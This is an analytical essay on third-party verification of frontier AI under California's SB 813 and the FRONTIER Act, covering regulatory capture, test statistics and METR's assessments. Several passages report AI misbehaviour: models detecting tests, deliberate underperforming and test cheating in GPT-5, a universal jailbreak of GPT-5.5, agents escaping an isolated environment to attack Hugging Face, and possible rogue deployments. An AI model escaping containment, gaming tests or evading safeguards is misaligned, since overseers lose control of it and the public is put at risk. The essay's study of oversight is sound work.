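Revocation is the strongest penalty in every version of the model, but it requires officials to admit that they licensed the wrong firm, and it is hardest to use when there are few verifiers. Suppose the law requires six developers to have a verifier, and three licensed firms serve two developers each. If the state revokes one firm's license and the others have no spare staff, it must choose between stopping the work of two developers that may have done nothing wrong, letting them continue unchecked, and giving the remaining firms more work than they can do well.

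Ball accepts that revocation is "a blunt instrument" and wants government to save it for serious misconduct, but minor misconduct then goes unpunished. Smaller penalties would help, such as a fine, a ban on taking new clients, or an outside manager who runs the verifier while its clients find another. A state could also require each verifier to keep its files in a form that a successor can use.

California has more freedom to suspend an IVO because hiring one is voluntary. A suspended IVO's clients can keep selling their products. The state may still hesitate if it has only one or two IVOs and wants the new law to look successful.

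### Capture through people

Client fees are the most obvious source of pressure on a verifier, but a body that charged no fees could still come to share the industry's point of view. Hadfield and Clark note that officials and companies often share professional networks, and that regulators depend on industry for information. They expect private regulators to face the same risk.

Expertise in frontier AI comes largely from the companies that build it. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluator METR, previously worked at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, another former OpenAI employee, launched an institute in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Former employees know where problems are likely to be, and some leave because they want more scrutiny. But they may still own shares in their former employers, have friends there and share the companies' assumptions. Ball's suggested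 limit on the proportion of staff from industry would reduce that risk, but it would also exclude some expertise.

The jobs staff hope to get next can matter more than the ones they have left. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps because toughness advertised their skill. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016), however, found that credit analysts favoured companies that later hired them. An AI tester's position looks more like the credit analyst's, because the tester's most likely next employer may be the company whose model they are testing. The enacted SB 813 has no waiting period for such moves, although the agency could add one to its rules on conflicts of interest.

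### Capture through donors and access

A nonprofit can refuse companies' money and rely on donors instead. Those donors may influence which risks it studies, and some may have made their fortunes in technology. The 2025 amendments would have made MROs report on their donors. Under the enacted law, the annual report has to describe only changes in funding that affect an IVO's independence, so the agency must ask about existing donors in the application.

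A verifier also depends on the developer for access to unreleased models, and under a voluntary scheme the developer can refuse access next time. The verifier therefore has a reason to soften its criticism even if it never accepts a fee. Compulsory access removes much of this pressure, and the FRONTIER Act would fine very large developers that denied their IVO access.

### Fathom's two roles

Fathom helped write SB 813 and might have become an MRO under it. It sponsored the bill, which in California means that it promoted the bill from outside the Legislature, and it counted itself among the few organisations able to qualify. The civil-society coalition doubted whether any American organisation could qualify "other than perhaps the sponsor". If the coalition was right, the Attorney General's duty to designate at least one MRO might have forced the state to choose Fathom.

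Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it accepts no corporate donations. This answers the suspicion that AI companies were paying for a friendly regulator, but a conflict of interest remains because a nonprofit can also gain income and influence from a licence.

Freedman's *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations* presents the proposal as the result of research that began with how the United States had governed earlier technologies when they were new. Freedman acknowledges that accreditation can become a "rubber stamp" and wants any verifier that loses its independence to lose its accreditation. That safeguard would also apply to Fathom if officials were willing to enforce it against the model's best-known supporter.

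Fathom has remained influential since the bill became law. In October 2026 it announced a council of former governors, national security leaders and AI experts to promote independent oversight. On 18 November Governor Newsom published a plan for carrying out the state's new AI laws, and Fathom said the same day that the plan reflected many of its recommendations. Advocates often help shape the laws they campaign for, and this is not improper, but the enacted law does not bar Fathom from applying to become an IVO. Fathom could resolve the potential conflict of interest by promising not to apply, or the agency could publish Fathom's advice alongside any application it makes.

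### The industry's complaint

AI companies, by contrast, feared in 2025 that MROs would listen too little to the people who build AI. TechNet warned that an "overly academic" approach would favour public disclosures and overlook companies' internal testing and safeguards. The Chamber of Commerce thought MROs would not understand how to apply their requirements at scale.

A standard that engineers cannot follow protects nobody, so a verifier needs to learn from companies what is practical. It could consult their engineers and publish what they said, but leave the decision to people with no stake in it.

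Giving companies control would also create an antitrust problem. In North Carolina, a state board made up mostly of dentists told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a board controlled by members of the trade is exempt from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it, with the power to veto or change particular decisions. An MRO run by AI companies would probably have failed that test, because the Attorney General could not change even its plan.

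## Can outside organisations tell whether an AI system is safe?

Even an honest verifier with a secure licence must be able to assess an AI system accurately. It has to check a company's compliance and judge whether its precautions are adequate, two jobs that the FRONTIER Act separates, and it may also have to measure what a model can do. These tasks need different evidence, and some are much more feasible than others.

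| Task | Evidence the verifier needs | Feasible in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the company followed its own procedures | Written policies, test logs, records of who approved a release, interviews with staff | Yes, if the company opens its records |
| Measure what a model can do | The model itself, ideally with its written reasoning; the company's exact prompts and scoring rules, to repeat its tests | Partly; the margins of error are wide for the most capable models |
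| Judge that the remaining risk is acceptable | All of the above, plus evidence about safeguards, security and likely attackers, and a definition of "acceptable" | Only as an expert opinion |

An outside organisation can check a developer's procedures much as an ordinary auditor would, but good records do not guarantee a safe product. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that documents show how a company intends its safeguards to work, not necessarily how they work under stress. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) argues that an assessment should cover results as well as process.

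Testing a model is hard because the test may measure the wrong skill. A quiz about dangerous germs may measure general knowledge of microbiology, and a hacking exercise may measure skill at puzzles. Small changes in wording can also change a model's score. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

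Even a well-designed test can become too easy. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, rates a model by how long the hardest tasks it can manage would take a skilled person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not determine the limit of the model's ability. METR has since used harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) finds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

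To judge the remaining risk, someone has to combine such results with guesses about who might misuse the model and how well the safeguards would hold. Buck, who works at the safety research group Redwood Research and posts on the forum LessWrong, thinks generating facts and analysing evidence may require very different skills. A team that is good at breaking into computer systems may not be good at weighing a company's whole safety argument. A licensing agency could therefore approve specialists for each kind of work instead of expecting every verifier to do both.

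### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a verifier wants to show that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one in 100,000 medical questions. It asks *n* questions and finds no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

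(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below three in 1,000. To show that the rate is probably below one in 100,000, the verifier needs about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 in total if one fails.

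At one cent per answer, 300,000 trials cost $3,000. If each trial is a long task that costs $100 in computing, they cost $30 million. Even a failure rate of one in 100,000 may not be very reassuring, because a chatbot that is asked ten million medical questions a day would give 100 dangerous answers daily.

The trials must also be independent. If the verifier asks 3,000 questions 100 times each, it learns much less than it would from 300,000 different questions, because a model tends to respond similarly each time it gets the same question. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. A clean result on short English questions is weak evidence of safety in long conversations in Hindi, or after the developer connects the same model to patients' records. Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use.

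Attackers cause a bigger problem, because they search for the rare input that works. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release. In six hours, its experts found a "universal jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. A random sample of ordinary requests might never have revealed it. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version.

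The 3/*n* rule has no equivalent for attacks. If experts try for 100 hours and fail, the verifier knows only that those experts could not break the safeguards in that time. A larger or more inventive group might still succeed.

### Why disasters cannot decide who keeps a licence

Hadfield and Clark's regulatory market relies on government measuring whether each private regulator achieves the required outcome. Government cannot do this for catastrophes, because it would need too many years of data. To show with 95% confidence that a frontier developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, which would take five developers about 600 years.

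Officials would learn even less from a verifier's own record. If a careful verifier oversaw two developers for three years, and each developer had a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster in any year, the verifier would have a 99.4% chance of finishing the period without a disaster. A careless verifier whose two developers each had a 1% chance per year would still have a 94.1% chance over the same period. Officials who looked only at disasters would probably renew both licences. If a disaster did happen, revoking a licence would come too late for the victims, and the verifier might have been careful but unlucky.

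Near misses are more useful because they show which precautions failed before anything worse happens. METR and Redwood Research investigated the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, the agents escaped from an isolated test environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and continued the attack for several days, with hundreds of agents eventually taking part. After such an incident, a licensing agency could ask what the developer's verifier had said about the isolation of test environments. A verifier that warned about the weakness deserves to keep its licence more than one that approved the test environment.

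Smaller incidents are more common, but a low count can mean either that a developer is safe or that nobody is looking for incidents. A verifier that could lose its licence because its clients reported many incidents would also have a reason to discourage reporting. The agency should instead reward verifiers for finding incidents early and for predicting the weaknesses behind them.

An agency could order rechecks like those in Gujarat without waiting for something to go wrong. A second verifier could repeat the first one's tests and check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. The agency could also give several verifiers the same model with planted faults and count how many each one finds. Of the possible substitutes for a measured outcome, only this one would let an agency compare all verifiers on the same problem. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a good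 score would not prove that a verifier can find everything, but a poor score would still be a sound reason to restrict its licence.

### What outside assessors found in 2025 and 2026

METR has published some of the most detailed accounts of this work. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 11 reports on particular models from 2025 and 2026. Developers took part in eight, and the other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. METR accepts no payment, but developers have given it free access to their models.

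METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. The review helped METR conclude that this was unlikely, and also exposed many cases of cheating on tests. But according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR's confidence in the results depended partly on OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist".

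METR then moved from assessing single models to assessing whole companies. In February and March 2026, it spent a month assessing AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored AI.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not yet make it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it, but METR expected this to change within months as the models improved.

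The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But they could redact their private information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusion. METR depends on good relationships with the companies, and says this affected how it designed the exercise and which redactions it challenged.

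METR has also reviewed companies' own judgements of risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate:

- Anthropic relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.
- It had counted one missing answer as a "no".
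- It overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A pass-or-fail certificate would have hidden the difference between a correct conclusion and a well-argued one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR saw some of it, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

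In the deepest assessment so far, METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models. Anthropic gave METR internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. METR found that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and thought that most of the acceleration came from AI.

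Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR wrote about 100 pages for Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reason is plausible, since publishing methods for faster AI development could increase the danger METR was studying. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and readers cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

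METR could at least disclose that the redactions affected its evidence, and it could publicly disagree with the company it was reviewing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider without access to private data could hardly have raised that objection.

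### How much access is enough?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines particular systems. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, trusts fewer of the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

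The paper recommends level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A developer determined to hide evidence, as PIP hid its cheap silicone, might therefore deceive even a competent, honest verifier.

For a deeper audit, the verifier needs access to the model's inner workings and details of how the company trained it. It also needs private interviews with staff and records of how the company used its computing power and made safety decisions. Computing records could reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned. To protect trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, or using AI to summarise it. AI summaries would save time, but the auditor would have to trust them.

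In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the leading AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported giving them access like that of employees. These evaluators could follow decisions as the company made them instead of reconstructing them later. But they would work every day beside the people they assess, so they would need an outside employer that could protect them if they published criticism.

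### Who can do the work?

Nobody keeps an official count of organisations that can assess frontier AI. Buck's incomplete list of past assessments names eight. Two are government bodies, the UK institute and CAISI in the United States. Three others, AI Lab Watch, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, rate companies without relying on secret evidence. The remaining three, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, are private organisations that have tested frontier models or reviewed developers' safety claims in depth.

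These organisations are small. When Business Insider interviewed METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, in 2026, METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said the obstacle was finding qualified people, not money. METR has since secured about $71 million in commitments.

Compulsory assessment under the FRONTIER Act would need much more capacity. If the Act covered five developers, IVOs would have to write at least ten reports a year. A team that spent 11 weeks on each report, as METR did on its assessment, could finish four a year, so three teams would have to work almost without a break. METR's assessment addressed only one question about one company, and left out biological weapons and cyberattacks.

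The shortage of experts weakens the argument that a profitable market would quickly produce enough verifiers. More money helps only if it brings in more experts, and many of them now work for the developers. Steady demand could persuade more people to train for the job over several years, but a law that required full assessments next year would be more likely to produce superficial ones.

Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to increase the supply of auditors without lowering quality. Small organisations could form consortia or subcontract work, so that no single organisation would need experts in all of biology, computer security and corporate governance. An accreditation programme could certify auditors at different levels and in different specialities. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, could set standards with government approval and withdraw accreditation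 from poor performers. Legislators could also give legal protection to researchers who test AI systems in good faith.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes work on AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Common methods would make training easier and let customers compare results. The Frontier Model Forum says technical standards for testing frontier capabilities do not exist yet, so assessors design their studies differently. Some narrower standards are under way. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions AEF-1, which covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency, and STREAM, which sets out what companies should publish about their tests for chemical and biological risks.

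Some problems would remain even with better training and more staff. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that assessors cannot easily predict how people will use or misuse a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Accreditation could show that a verifier is competent, but the law would still have to specify which risks the verifier should examine.

### How long does a certificate stay true?

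An assessment describes a system at one moment. Brundage and colleagues warn that its conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change the model and the software around it, and users find new uses for it. Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models around the time of METR's 11-week assessment. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it covered.

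The models' abilities change quickly too. METR found in November 2026 that the length of task models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase in a year. A safeguard that was adequate for last year's model may be inadequate for its successor, even if the company has followed the same procedures.

A verifier could deal with this by stating exactly what its certificate covers. For a medical chatbot, that might be the version of the model, its safeguards, and the records and tools it can use. The certificate would lapse when any of these changed. But if the developer updated the chatbot every week, each certificate would lapse within a week. Exempting "minor" updates would require someone to decide which updates were minor, and a small change can have unexpected effects.

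Brundage and colleagues propose checking different things at different intervals. An auditor would examine a company's management and safety culture periodically, since these change slowly. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated tests would run continuously on the product. In the earlier example, repeating 300,000 short questions after every update would cost $3,000 each time. The verifier would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, because otherwise the developer could train the model to pass.

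METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) also favours regularly assessing whole companies over checking a model once at its public release, much as Ball proposes certifying companies instead of models.

California's enacted law allows an IVO's audit to be used as evidence in a lawsuit but leaves the courts to decide when an audit is too old to matter. If a chatbot harms someone six months after an audit, the lawyers will first have to establish how much of the audited system was still in use.
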